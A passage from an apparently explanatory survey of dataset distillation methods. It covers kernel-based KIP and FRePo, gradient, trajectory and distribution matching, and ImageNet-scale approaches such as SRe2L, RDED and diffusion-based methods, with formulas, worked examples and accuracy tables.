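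With the kernel of a network with one hidden layer, ten KIP images gave 39.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.4% for ten random real images. A hundred KIP images gave 49.1%. Actual networks of this kind reached 36.2% when trained on ten KIP images and 45.7% when trained on 100. Learned labels, together with random alterations of the real images, raised the kernel's accuracy with 100 images to 53.1%. However, learned labels often made actual networks worse, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the labels had overfitted to kernel regression.

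Nguyen and colleagues also tried drawing a kernel at random for each step. Images made with a mix of six kernels did better on average across the six than images made with any one of them. On two architectures whose kernels were not used in the optimisation, KIP images still beat real images, but they transferred less well.

### FRePo

In *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression*, Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba (2022) used an ordinary finite network instead of an infinitely wide one. Their method, FRePo, treats everything below the network's last layer as a fixed feature extractor. The kernel is the inner product of the features the network computes for two images. Training the last layer to convergence under squared error then has an exact solution, and the gradient passes back through the kernel and the feature extractor to the pixels.

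This gradient ignores how the synthetic images would change the features if the whole network trained on them. Zhou and colleagues assumed that data good for training the last layer is also good for training the rest. To prevent the images from overfitting to one set of features, they kept a pool of networks with different starting weights and at different stages of training. Each outer step picks one network from the pool, updates the images and labels using its features, and then trains that network for one step on the updated data. They replaced each network with a fresh one after a set number of steps.

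The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of finite networks trained on each method's data. The middle column shows a later convolutional version of KIP, which took thousands of GPU hours, according to Zhou and colleagues.

| Images per class | KIP, one hidden layer | KIP, convolutional | FRePo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.2% | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| 10 | 45.7% | 62.7% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 46.9% | 68.6% | 71.7% |

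These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the columns use different networks. FRePo also needed a wider network than some competing methods, because kernel regression works poorly with few features. Its main advantage was efficiency. Zhou and colleagues reported training about 100 times faster than earlier methods with a tenth of the memory, which let them try ImageNet-1K. One synthetic image per class gave 7.5% accuracy there, compared with 1.1% for random real images.

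### How few examples are enough

Researchers have also studied how small a distilled set can be while still reproducing a model trained on the full data. In *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets*, Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues (2023) gave what they describe as the first proof that small distilled sets exist for a broad class of kernels. The size of their sets grows in proportion to the number of random features needed to approximate the kernel, and that number can be large.

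Chen, Huang and Weng (2024), in *Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression*, showed that one example per category is enough in many cases. The trained weights are a combination of the synthetic examples' features, so fewer than $k$ examples generally cannot supply the $k$ independent sets of weights that $k$ categories require. In the simplest case, with no penalty on the distilled set and $W$ now holding one row of weights per category, exactly $k$ examples have to satisfy

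$$\phi(X_s)=W^{+}Y_s$$

Here the columns of $\phi(X_s)$ and $Y_s$ are the features and labels of the synthetic images, and $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the original model's weight matrix. A program can train the original model, calculate these features and compute the images from them without an outer loop. On CIFAR-100 this was 15,840 times faster than KIP. The real data influence the images only through $W$, so the distilled set in effect encodes the trained model.

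The result relies on several assumptions:

- The final model must use the same fixed features as the original.
- Some input must exist for every combination of feature values. Fully connected networks meet this condition if no layer is wider than the one before, the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function can take every value, as the leaky version of the common ReLU function can.
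- The penalty used in training on the distilled set must not be too large. In the one-weight model, suppose that the label is 3 and the target weight is also 3. With $\lambda=0.25$, the input $x=0.5$ works exactly. With $\lambda=0.5$, no input gives a weight above 2.12.

A set that has to work for several learners needs more examples. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Izzo and Zou that reproducing a linear ridge model for every value of $\lambda$ with one set takes as many examples as input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 this means 3,072 instead of ten. The 2018 bound gave the same number for a linear model that has to reach its optimum from any starting weights.

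The question remains open for deep networks. If the layers get wider, the features of all possible images fill only part of the feature space, and the features the formula requires may not belong to any image. Chen and colleagues prove that one example per category is then not enough in general, although $k+1$ can be enough if the network has no non-linear activations. A larger gap is that the theorems keep $\phi$ fixed, while ordinary training changes it. A network trained from scratch must also learn useful features from the data. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) studies networks that learn features by gradient descent, which is closer to normal practice.

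### Linear classifiers on pretrained models

The features really are fixed in many computer-vision projects, which freeze the weights of a large pretrained model (the encoder) and train only a linear classifier (a *linear probe*) on the features it produces.

*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann, 2025) makes distilled sets for this purpose with linear gradient matching. At each step, the method draws a random linear classifier and computes the gradient of its loss on real images and on synthetic images. It then adjusts the synthetic images so that the two gradients point in the same direction. It never trains the classifier during distillation.

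Cazenavette and colleagues tested four encoders: CLIP, DINO-v2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3. The table gives their ImageNet-1K accuracies with one image per class. The rows show which encoder was used to make the images, and the columns show which was used with them afterwards. They used the column's encoder to choose the real images near the category average.

| Training images | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
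|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made with CLIP | 63.0% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 39.5% |
| Made with DINO-v2 | 54.1% | 75.0% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| Made with EVA-02 | 55.5% | 65.9% | 70.3% | 51.8% |
| Made with MoCo-v3 | 41.4% | 66.9% | 57.2% | 63.2% |
| Random real images | 31.7% | 50.3% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| Real images nearest the category average | 53.9% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 57.4% |
| Full dataset | 78.7% | 83.0% | 81.7% | 76.5% |

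With DINO-v2, training on 1,000 synthetic images gave 75.0% accuracy, eight points below training on the full 1.3 million images. Most of the difference from FRePo's 7.5% comes from the encoder, which had already learned from a large collection of images. With the same encoder, even one random photograph per category gave 50.3%.

When the encoder changed, the distilled images always beat random real images, but they beat the best real images in only five of the twelve pairings. The distilled images generally transferred better between encoders whose measures of image similarity matched more closely. Transfer was worst between CLIP and MoCo-v3, whose measures matched least.

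The images also reflect which features the encoder relies on. Cazenavette and colleagues distilled a dataset in which each of four dog breeds always appeared against its own background. Distilling with DINO-v2 produced recognisable dogs, while distilling with MoCo-v3 produced images that showed little except the backgrounds. On a test set that paired the breeds with different backgrounds, a probe trained on the full dataset scored 78.1% with DINO-v2 but only 35.8% with MoCo-v3.

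Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to the ridge formula in *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models*. They used it to solve for the classifier that the synthetic images produce, measured that classifier's loss on real features, and differentiated through the solution. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy in the outer loss raised average accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, from 82.1% to 85.0%. They tested the images by training a new linear classifier step by step with Adam instead of using the formula, so the images work with at least one training procedure other than the one used to create them.

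On ImageNet-1K, this method averaged 68.2% across the four encoders, about the same as linear gradient matching at 67.8%. With DINO-v2 it was about 14 times faster, taking roughly half an hour to optimise instead of seven hours, and used an eighth of the memory. *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching* (2026) also claims better accuracy and efficiency than linear gradient matching. Real images are still a strong baseline. On ImageNet-100 with DINO-v2, one real image per category, chosen by a standard coreset method, gave 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for Peng and colleagues' method. With ten images per category, their method beat real images near the category average by 0.9 points.

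The faster method's images transferred much worse between encoders. For images made with DINO-v2, accuracy fell from 89.2% to an average of 50.9% on the other three encoders. In all twelve pairings of different encoders, Peng and colleagues' images did worse than one random real photograph per category. On the same dataset, images made with DINO-v2 by linear gradient matching averaged 80.9% on the other three encoders.

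Most of this difference probably comes from two restrictions that Cazenavette and colleagues placed on the images. They built each image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to full resolution, and added the finer layers gradually, which discourages fine patterns that only one encoder responds to. At each step they also applied random flips, crops and noise to several copies of every image. Without the layers, average accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by 1.5 points with the same encoder but by 10.7 points with a different one. Without the random alterations, average accuracy fell from 87.2% to 68.6% with the same encoder, and from 77.8% to 33.3% with a different one.

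## Matching gradients, weights or features instead of the final loss

Kernel methods simplify the inner loop by restricting the model. Another family of methods keeps an ordinary neural network but changes the outer loop's objective. These methods optimise the synthetic data to produce similar gradients, weights or average features in the proxy model to those produced by the real data, rather than to minimise the trained network's loss on real data. Differentiating any of these comparisons takes less computation than differentiating the final loss, but a close match does not guarantee a good final model.

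### Gradient matching

The starting point for Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, was that a network trained on the synthetic set should end up with nearly the same weights as one trained on the real set. If a network's output varies smoothly with its weights, the two networks will then also behave alike. It is hard to aim directly at the final weights, because they may be far from the starting weights and the program can only afford a limited number of training steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore wanted the two networks to stay close throughout training. In early experiments they stayed so close that a single network was enough, and the program could compare the two gradients at that network's current weights:

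$$\min_S\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}D\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(S,\theta_t),\;\nabla_\theta\,\ell(T,\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights of a proxy that trains on the synthetic set $S$, $T$ is the real data, and $K$ is the number of comparisons in each training run. The distance $D$ takes each neuron or filter separately. If $g_i^S$ and $g_i^T$ are the gradients for the weights that feed into unit $i$, then

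$$D=\sum_i\left(1-\frac{g_i^S\cdot g_i^T}{\|g_i^S\|\,\|g_i^T\|}\right)$$

Each term is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. In a test with one MNIST image per class, an ordinary squared difference worked slightly better for a simple convolutional network (92.7% against 91.7%) but much worse for the deeper ResNet-18 (68.0% against 89.4%).

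The method needs the labelled real data, an architecture for the proxy and a way to draw starting weights. The labels of the synthetic images stay fixed, and the program repeats these steps:

1. Draw random starting weights for the proxy.
2. For each category, calculate the gradient on a batch of 256 real images and the gradient on the synthetic images.
3. Change the synthetic pixels a little to bring the two gradients closer together.
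4. Train the proxy for some steps on the updated synthetic set, then return to step 2.

After $K$ comparisons, the program restarts with new weights, up to 1,000 times. For ten images per class, Zhao and colleagues made ten comparisons per start, with 50 training steps after each. For one image per class, they made one comparison per start, so they never trained the proxy and matched gradients only at random weights.

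Step 3 still differentiates a gradient, which requires second derivatives, but it doesn't go back through earlier training steps, so memory use does not grow with the length of the run. For ten CIFAR-10 images per class, optimisation took 105 minutes and 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 214 minutes and 3.2 gigabytes for the original 2018 method on the same architecture. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 39.1% against 36.8%. Larger sets still take a lot of computation. *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching* (Zhao and Bilen, 2021) reports that a set with 50 images per class requires 50,000 updates of the images and 500,000 passes of network training over them.

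### When matching gradients lead to different models

*Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) gives the reasoning behind gradient matching. If the gradients on synthetic and real data match, training follows the same path on both. This holds only if the gradients match in both length and direction at every set of weights that training passes through.

The one-weight model $y=\theta x$ shows how matching gradients can go wrong. The gradient of its loss on a point $(x,y)$ is $x^2\theta-xy$. If the real data is the point $(1,3)$, the gradient is $\theta-3$. If the synthetic data is the point $(0.5,6)$, the gradient is $0.25\theta-3$. Both are $-3$ at a starting weight of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, training then goes as follows:

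| Training steps | Weight, real point | Weight, synthetic point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 3.96 |
| Limit | 3 | 12 |

The first step is identical, but the final models are very different. A second comparison at a weight of 1.5 would have revealed the problem, because the gradients there are $-1.5$ and $-2.625$. Only $(1,3)$ and its mirror image $(-1,-3)$ match the real gradient at both weights. The method therefore compares gradients along a training path and from many random starts, although a real network has far too many possible weights to check them all. The direction-only distance is also weaker than the comparison in this example, because with a single weight it checks only that both gradients have the same sign.

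Gradient matching can also fail when categories look alike. In *Dataset Condensation with Contrastive Signals* (2022), gradient-matched images did worse than random real images on datasets of automobiles, terriers and fish, each with closely related categories. This is probably because the method matches gradients for each category separately, so an image for one breed of terrier can reproduce much of what all terriers have in common without emphasising the features that distinguish the breeds.

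### Differentiable augmentation

Image classifiers usually train on images with random alterations, such as crops, rotations and colour changes. This data augmentation helps most when there are few images, but synthetic images optimised without it may not work well with it. Zhao and Bilen addressed this with *differentiable Siamese augmentation*, which applies the alterations during distillation too. The alterations must be differentiable so that the gradient can reach the original synthetic pixels.

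"Siamese" means that the real and synthetic batches get the same random alteration at each step, such as a rotation by the same angle. Yu and colleagues explain that this avoids an averaging effect. If the program rotated every real image by a different angle, the synthetic images would have to match a blend of all the angles.

For gradient matching on CIFAR-10, augmentation raised accuracy from 44.9% to 52.1% with ten images per class, but only from 28.3% to 28.8% with one. Part of the gain may come from also training the final model with augmentation, which the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments did not do. *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026) still uses the technique to train the final models.

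### Trajectory matching

Gradient matching compares single steps, while the final model takes many steps on the same synthetic images, and small errors can add up. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, compared the results of longer stretches of training. For CIFAR, they first trained 200 networks, called *experts*, on the full real dataset and saved each network's weights after every pass through the data. Distillation then needs only these saved weights, and not the real images. Each outer step has four parts:

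1. Choose an expert and one of its earlier checkpoints at random, and copy the weights $\theta^*_t$ into a new network, the student.
2. Train the student for $N$ steps on small batches of synthetic images.
3. Compare its weights $\hat\theta_{t+N}$ with the expert's weights $\theta^*_{t+M}$, which the expert reached after $M$ more steps on real data.
4. Differentiate back through the $N$ student steps, and adjust the synthetic pixels and the student's learning rate.

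$M$ is much larger than $N$, so a few steps on synthetic data have to do the work of many on real data. The loss is

$$L=\frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the squared distance that the expert moved. The loss is 1 if the student stays where it started and 0 if it reaches the expert's later weights. Without the denominator, later parts of training would contribute little to the loss, because experts move less there. In the one-weight example, the synthetic point $(0.5,6)$ matches the real point exactly after one step. Over three steps, the student reaches 3.96 instead of 2.63, which gives a loss of 0.26, so the outer loop would correct the point.

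Cazenavette and colleagues tested whether the longer comparison mattered. With one image per class on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories, very short stretches generally gave worse accuracy, and the best results came when both $N$ and $M$ were fairly large. They also measured how close a network trained on synthetic images could get to the weights that real training reaches after a given number of steps. For larger numbers of steps, networks trained on gradient-matched images fell short of those weights, while networks trained on trajectory-matched images came much closer. Both results suggest that errors accumulate when the method matches only single steps.

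The experts have to be trained and stored first, but every later distillation of the same dataset can reuse them. Training the 200 CIFAR experts took about eight GPU hours in total, and storing them took about 60 megabytes each, or 12 gigabytes altogether. The larger problem is memory during distillation, which grows with $N$. *Scaling Up Dataset Distillation to ImageNet-1K with Constant Memory* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites 47 gigabytes for 30 steps on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class. Gradient matching saves memory by handling one category at a time, but this suits trajectory matching less well because the experts learned all the categories together.

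Trajectory matching also has a characteristic error, which builds up as the final model trains. During distillation, the student always starts from an expert's weights, but the final model starts from random weights and trains only on the synthetic images. After the first stretch of training, it is already slightly off any expert's path, and the images were not optimised for that position. *Neural Spectral Decomposition for Dataset Distillation* (2024) calls this cumulative trajectory error. One remedy is Flat Trajectory Distillation, which, according to *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), encourages flatter expert trajectories so that small deviations matter less.

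The method is also tied to the proxy's architecture, since subtracting one network's weights from another's makes sense only if both have the same layout. Cazenavette and colleagues tried comparing the networks' outputs instead, which would avoid this restriction, but saw no clear improvement.

### Reducing memory and choosing the right part of training

Cui and colleagues reduced the memory problem with a method called TESLA. With plain gradient descent, the student's final weights are its starting weights minus the learning rate $\eta$ times the sum of the gradients from all the batches. Let $B_i$ be the $i$th synthetic batch and $g_i$ its gradient. TESLA calculates the effect of changing that batch on the squared distance to the expert as

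$$-2\eta\,(\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial B_i}$$

The term in brackets is the same for every batch, so the program can train the student once to compute it, then handle the batches one at a time and free the memory after each. Memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. Cui and colleagues reported about a sixfold reduction in memory use with almost no increase in running time.

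Cui and colleagues describe this calculation as exact, but the formula omits how changing an early batch changes the student's weights at every later step, and therefore the later gradients. Suppose the one-weight model starts at 0 and takes two steps on the point $(1,y)$ with a learning rate of 0.5. Its final weight is $0.75y$, so raising the label by 1 raises the weight by 0.75. TESLA adds only the direct effects of the two steps, which gives 1. Cui and colleagues found that TESLA performed as well as the original method in their experiments, so the missing terms may matter little over short stretches with small steps, though the mathematics does not guarantee this.

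TESLA also takes soft labels for the synthetic images from the expert. Cui and colleagues added these labels because hard labels gave only 0.7% accuracy on ImageNet-1K with one image per class. Optimising the labels together with the images gave only small gains, perhaps because it made the matching problem harder. *Dataset Distillation via Adversarial Prediction Matching* (2023), which matches predictions instead of weights, reports using 2.5 times less memory than TESLA for ImageNet-1K, even when it updates 500 images at once.

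Which part of the expert's training to match depends on the size of the synthetic set. Networks tend to learn simple, common patterns early and unusual cases later. A set with one image per class has no room for unusual cases, but a larger set needs them to keep improving. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) therefore matches earlier parts of expert training for small sets and later parts for larger ones. It also optimises soft labels along with the images. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* describes a variant that adjusts the length of the matched stretch during distillation and another that needs only two checkpoints from each expert.

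### Distribution matching

Zhao and Bilen removed the inner loop altogether. Their method, distribution matching, passes real and synthetic images through a network with random weights and compares the average features for each category. For category $c$, let $T_c$ be the real images and $S_c$ the synthetic ones. Let $\psi_\vartheta$ be a network with random weights $\vartheta$, and $a_\omega$ a random alteration that is the same for both sets. The synthetic images should minimise

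$$\mathbb{E}_{\vartheta,\omega}\sum_c\left\|\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x\in T_c}\psi_\vartheta(a_\omega(x))-\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{s\in S_c}\psi_\vartheta(a_\omega(s))\right\|^2$$

Each update draws a new random network, calculates two averages for each category, one from a batch of real images and one from the synthetic images, and changes the synthetic pixels to reduce the difference. The update needs only an ordinary backward pass, without second derivatives, and the network is never trained. The categories don't interact, so separate machines can optimise them in parallel.

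With 50 synthetic images per class for CIFAR-10, distribution matching took less than 20 minutes to reach the accuracy that gradient matching with augmentation reached in 15 hours on the same hardware. This speed let Zhao and Bilen make much larger sets. A model trained on 1,250 synthetic images per class, a quarter of the size of CIFAR-10, reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the full dataset. The synthetic images' advantage over random real images shrank as the sets grew.

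To explain why untrained networks provide useful features, Zhao and Bilen point to earlier findings that random networks roughly preserve distances between images, so images of the same category tend to stay closer together than images of different ones. They also tried networks at nine levels of training, which had little effect on accuracy. For 50 images per class, accuracy was 63.0% with random networks and between 60.0% and 63.0% with trained ones. Poorly trained networks produced blurry images with checkerboard patterns, while well-trained ones produced colourful images with twisting patterns. So for this method, the proxy's weights affect how the images look much more than how well they work, although all these networks had the same architecture.

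### What equal averages leave out

Two sets of images can have the same average features and still be very different. Suppose a network gives each image a single feature. Half of the real images in category A have a value of 0 and the other half have a value of 4, while every image in category B has a value of 2, so both categories have an average of 2. One synthetic image per category, with a value of 2, matches both averages, but a classifier trained on these two images could not use the feature to tell the categories apart. A classifier trained on the real data could do so easily, because no image in category A has a value near 2.

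Using many networks reduces this problem. If another network calculates the square of the same feature, the real average for category A is 8, while the synthetic image gives 4. In principle, if the averages agree for a rich enough collection of features, the whole distributions must agree, but a few synthetic images cannot match every average. The loss also does not give more weight to the features that separate categories. It does not measure the spread of values or the relationships between features, except where a random network computes a feature whose average depends on them.

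To test how much the networks help, Zhao and Bilen matched average pixel values without a network or augmentation. With 50 images per class, this gave 50.9% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for the full method. In *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute the basic method's weaknesses to two other causes: it has far fewer synthetic features than real ones, and it uses random networks without checking whether they are suitable for measuring distances. They fit more varied synthetic features into the same storage, select networks better, and add a term that takes the classes into account.

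Distribution matching is closely related to gradient matching. For one training image of category $y$ with features $e$, the gradient for the last layer's weights to output $j$ is

$$g_j=(p_j-1)\,e\;\;\text{if } j=y,\qquad g_j=p_j\,e\;\;\text{otherwise}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to category $j$. An untrained network with ten categories gives each one a probability of about 0.1, so every image of category $y$ has the same factors, $-0.9$ for the correct output and $0.1$ for the others. The average gradient is then a fixed multiple of the average features, and matching one also matches the other. This equivalence covers only the last layer, while gradient matching also compares the layers below it.

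The two methods diverge once the network has been trained. An image whose correct category gets a probability of 0.99 from the network has a factor of $-0.01$, while one whose correct category gets 0.2 has a factor of $-0.8$. The second image counts 80 times as much in gradient matching but the same in distribution matching. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) suggests that a similar weighting of features may explain why gradient matching sometimes works better. The same weighting also makes gradient matching more dependent on which images a particular proxy classifies poorly.

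### Results on CIFAR-10, 2020–2022

The table shows the CIFAR-10 test accuracy that each method originally reported. The figures for real images and the first three synthetic methods come from Zhao and Bilen's comparison, and those for trajectory matching come from Cazenavette and colleagues.

| Training data | 1 image per class | 10 images per class | 50 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 14.4% | 26.0% | 43.4% |
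| Real images chosen by herding | 21.5% | 31.6% | 40.4% |
| Gradient matching (2020) | 28.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% |
| Gradient matching with augmentation (2021) | 28.8% | 52.1% | 60.6% |
| Distribution matching (2021) | 26.0% | 48.9% | 63.0% |
| Trajectory matching (2022) | 46.3% | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| Full dataset (5,000 images per class) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.8% |

Research has since moved on to larger images and datasets, but these results show that comparing longer stretches of training helped. Trajectory matching was the most accurate at every size, with the largest lead at one image per class. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of FRePo, which used a wider network. Increasing the number of trajectory-matched images per class from one to ten added 19 points of accuracy, while increasing it from ten to 50 added only six.

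Distribution matching did worse than augmented gradient matching at the two smaller set sizes but better at 50 images per class. Zhao and Bilen suggest that gradient matching does worse at larger sizes because the proxy model can train for only a limited number of steps, so it fits a small set better than a large one.

Training details also affect the comparison. The last three synthetic methods used augmentation when training the final model. The figures for real images are the same as in Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper, where the CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without it, so augmentation probably explains some of the difference between real and synthetic images. *DC-BENCH* (2022), a benchmark of these methods, found that the choice of augmentation can change test accuracy substantially even with the same synthetic images and architecture. For one and ten images per class, trajectory matching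 also used whitening, a preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixels. Cazenavette and colleagues reported that whitening was not essential, although without it they had to use checkpoints from later in the experts' training.

For all the synthetic sets in the table, the proxy and the final model had the same architecture, a small network with three convolutional blocks. Only the random starting weights were new, so the accuracies do not show how well the images would train a different kind of network.

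## Distilling ImageNet: separate stages, generative models and soft labels

Most of the matching methods were designed for small images and small networks. An ImageNet-1K image at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 adjustable values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and the dataset has 100 times as many classes. Distilling it to ten images per class therefore means optimising 1.5 billion values, compared with 307,200 for CIFAR-10. Since 2023, most methods for datasets of this size have stopped training a network inside the optimisation loop. They instead use models already trained on the full dataset, and much of their accuracy comes from the labels those models provide.

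### Why two nested loops become too expensive

A two-level method has to keep real data, synthetic data and a network in training in memory together, and all three are larger for ImageNet. Yin, Xing and Shen (2023), in *Squeeze, Recover and Relabel*, measured memory use on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories of 64-by-64-pixel images. With a small convolutional network and one image per class, trajectory matching used 48.9 gigabytes of graphics memory. Their method used 4.2 gigabytes and updated each image about 50 times faster. TESLA, the memory-saving version of trajectory matching, scaled to ImageNet-1K, but only with shrunken images. Ten images per class gave 17.8% accuracy with a small network and 7.7% with the larger ResNet-18.

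More memory would not have solved the whole problem. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) calculated the trajectory-matching loss of many different subsets of Tiny-ImageNet, using ResNet-18 as the proxy. The loss was about 0.999 for all of them, the value it would have if the student had hardly moved, although networks trained on these subsets differed widely in accuracy. The loss therefore gave the optimiser almost no information about how to improve the data. When the researchers ran a trajectory-matching method on ResNet-18, 10,000 updates hardly changed the loss or the accuracy.

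### SRe2L in three stages

SRe2L, a method by Yin and colleagues, trains one network on the real data and then freezes its weights. Its stages run one after another, so it never has to differentiate through training.

The first stage, *squeeze*, trains a classifier on the full dataset in the ordinary way. The classifier needs batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network to a standard mean and variance. During training, each layer keeps a running record of the mean and variance of its inputs. For ImageNet-1K, Yin and colleagues downloaded a trained ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy.

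The second stage, *recover*, starts from random noise. The program gives each image a category $y$ and adjusts the pixels of a batch of images $x$ to minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\sum_l\Big(\|\mu_l(x)-\hat\mu_l\|+\|\sigma_l^2(x)-\hat\sigma_l^2\|\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the fixed classifier, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. For each normalisation layer $l$, $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ are the mean and variance that the synthetic batch produces, while $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$ are the recorded values from real photographs. The first term pushes each image towards one that the classifier assigns to the right category. Many unnatural patterns could achieve that, so the second term pushes the batch's statistics inside the network towards those of real photographs.

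At each update, the program enlarges a random crop of the image to full size, passes it to the classifier, and changes only that crop. The finished image therefore has small features of its category scattered across it, such as several volcano tops or shark bodies. This stage uses no real images and no second derivatives.

The third stage, *relabel*, takes many random crops of each finished image and records the classifier's probabilities for each one. The final model later trains on the same crops with these soft labels. Yin and colleagues soften the labels by dividing the classifier's raw outputs by a *temperature* $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities:

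$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

Suppose three categories have raw outputs of 10, 5 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and almost zero. At 20, the temperature Yin and colleagues chose, they are 42%, 33% and 25%, so the student learns much more about how the wrong categories compare.

With 50 images per class, ResNet-18 reached 46.8% on ImageNet-1K and the larger ResNet-101 reached 60.8%, but a small vision transformer, whose architecture is very different, reached only 15.4% on the same data. It reached 25.4% when a similar transformer replaced ResNet-18 in making the data. Yin and colleagues suggest that transformers need more training data in general, but the ten-point difference must have another cause, most obviously the choice of proxy. The labels were also most accurate when they came from the same network that had guided the images.

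A better classifier could produce worse data. On Tiny-ImageNet, training the classifier eight times as long lowered the final model's accuracy from 37.9% to 23.9%. Yin and colleagues concluded that images are harder to recover from a network that has trained for longer.

SRe2L's images of the same category also tend to look alike. *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* (Xiao and He, 2026) attributes this to SRe2L's batches, which mix categories and have to match statistics for the whole dataset, so nothing makes two images of the same category differ. Xiao and He instead optimise the images of one category together, against statistics recorded for that category. With 200 images per class, this lowered the average similarity within a category from 0.84 to 0.79, compared with 0.70 for real photographs. *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation*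 (2026) groups the real images by difficulty and records separate statistics for each group. According to *Hard Labels In!* (2025), the recover stage also lacks unusual real examples because it excludes the original dataset.

### RDED and FADRM+

Real photographs are an easy source of variety. *On the Diversity and Realism of Distilled Dataset* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced RDED, which crops real images, keeps the crops that a trained classifier recognises most confidently, and stitches several of them into each new image, without optimising any pixels. A teacher then provides soft labels, as in SRe2L. Sun and colleagues made ten images per class for ImageNet-1K in seven minutes on one graphics card, and a ResNet-18 trained on them reached 42% accuracy. They put the previous best result at 21%, after six hours of computation.

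RDED is close to a coreset method, except that it selects pieces of photographs instead of whole ones. Dey and colleagues found that, of five large-scale methods, only RDED reliably beat randomly chosen photographs with hard labels. They suspect that it selects too many easy examples because it favours crops that a model classifies confidently, and that easy examples suit a small set better than a large one.

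FADRM starts from selected pieces of real images and then optimises their pixels. The basic version uses only ResNet-18 for this, while FADRM+ uses several networks. According to *FADRM* (2025), FADRM+ beats earlier methods for final models of various sizes.

Whether the additional optimisation helps depends on the labels. In *Dataset Distillation via Drifting*, Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues (2026) retrained ResNet-18 on many published distilled sets under the same conditions. When a teacher labelled every crop, ten images per class gave 49.2% accuracy with FADRM+ and 46.7% with RDED. With hard labels, RDED scored 22.1% and FADRM+ 20.5%, and at 50 images per class RDED's lead grew to almost eight points. Optimising the images against classifiers seems to have made them more useful for copying a teacher but less useful for learning without one.

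### Images from a diffusion model

Another approach uses an image generator to keep the synthetic images realistic. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then generate a new image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Many of these models work on a *latent code*, a compressed version of the image, and decode it into pixels at the end. A category name or text prompt determines what the image shows.

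Methods differ in how they use the generator to produce a small, representative set. Minimax Diffusion fine-tunes the generator so that the features of its images match those of real ones. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Embedding Optimization for Diffusion-Based Dataset Distillation*, describe this as resource-intensive for large datasets. Other methods leave the generator's weights fixed. D4M clusters the latent codes of each category's real images and generates one image from each cluster's centre. MGD3 uses clusters to steer the noise removal towards different kinds of image within a category, and ManifoldGD also guides a fixed generator.

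Li and colleagues argue that cluster centres lie too close together, which makes the generated images too similar. In their analysis, if a share $\alpha$ of the first cluster belongs to the second group, and a share $\beta$ of the second cluster belongs to the first, the distance between the centres shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha-\beta$. But the analysis assumes that the misplaced images are typical of their own group. A clustering program assigns each image to the nearest centre, so only borderline images end up in the wrong cluster. For two overlapping bell curves with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, clustering puts the centres at about −1.17 and 1.17, which is further apart than the true means.

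Li and colleagues instead optimise the latent codes directly, adjusting them until their mean and covariance match those of the real images, with a penalty for codes that resemble one another. The fixed generator then turns the codes into pictures. They report more varied images and higher accuracy than with cluster-based methods. These results may hold even if their explanation is wrong.

These generators have usually been trained on the full dataset already, and Cazenavette and colleagues left diffusion methods out of their main comparison for this reason. Such a generator can produce new images of any ImageNet category, so its weights must hold a great deal of information about how those categories look and vary. Papers don't count these weights in the size of the distilled set, which is fair as a measure of storage, because the final model needs only the finished images. But the set is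 then a selection from what a large model has learned, and training that model takes additional compute. For a dataset unlike the generator's training data, somebody would have to train or adapt a generator first.

### Covering the real images without a classifier or a generator

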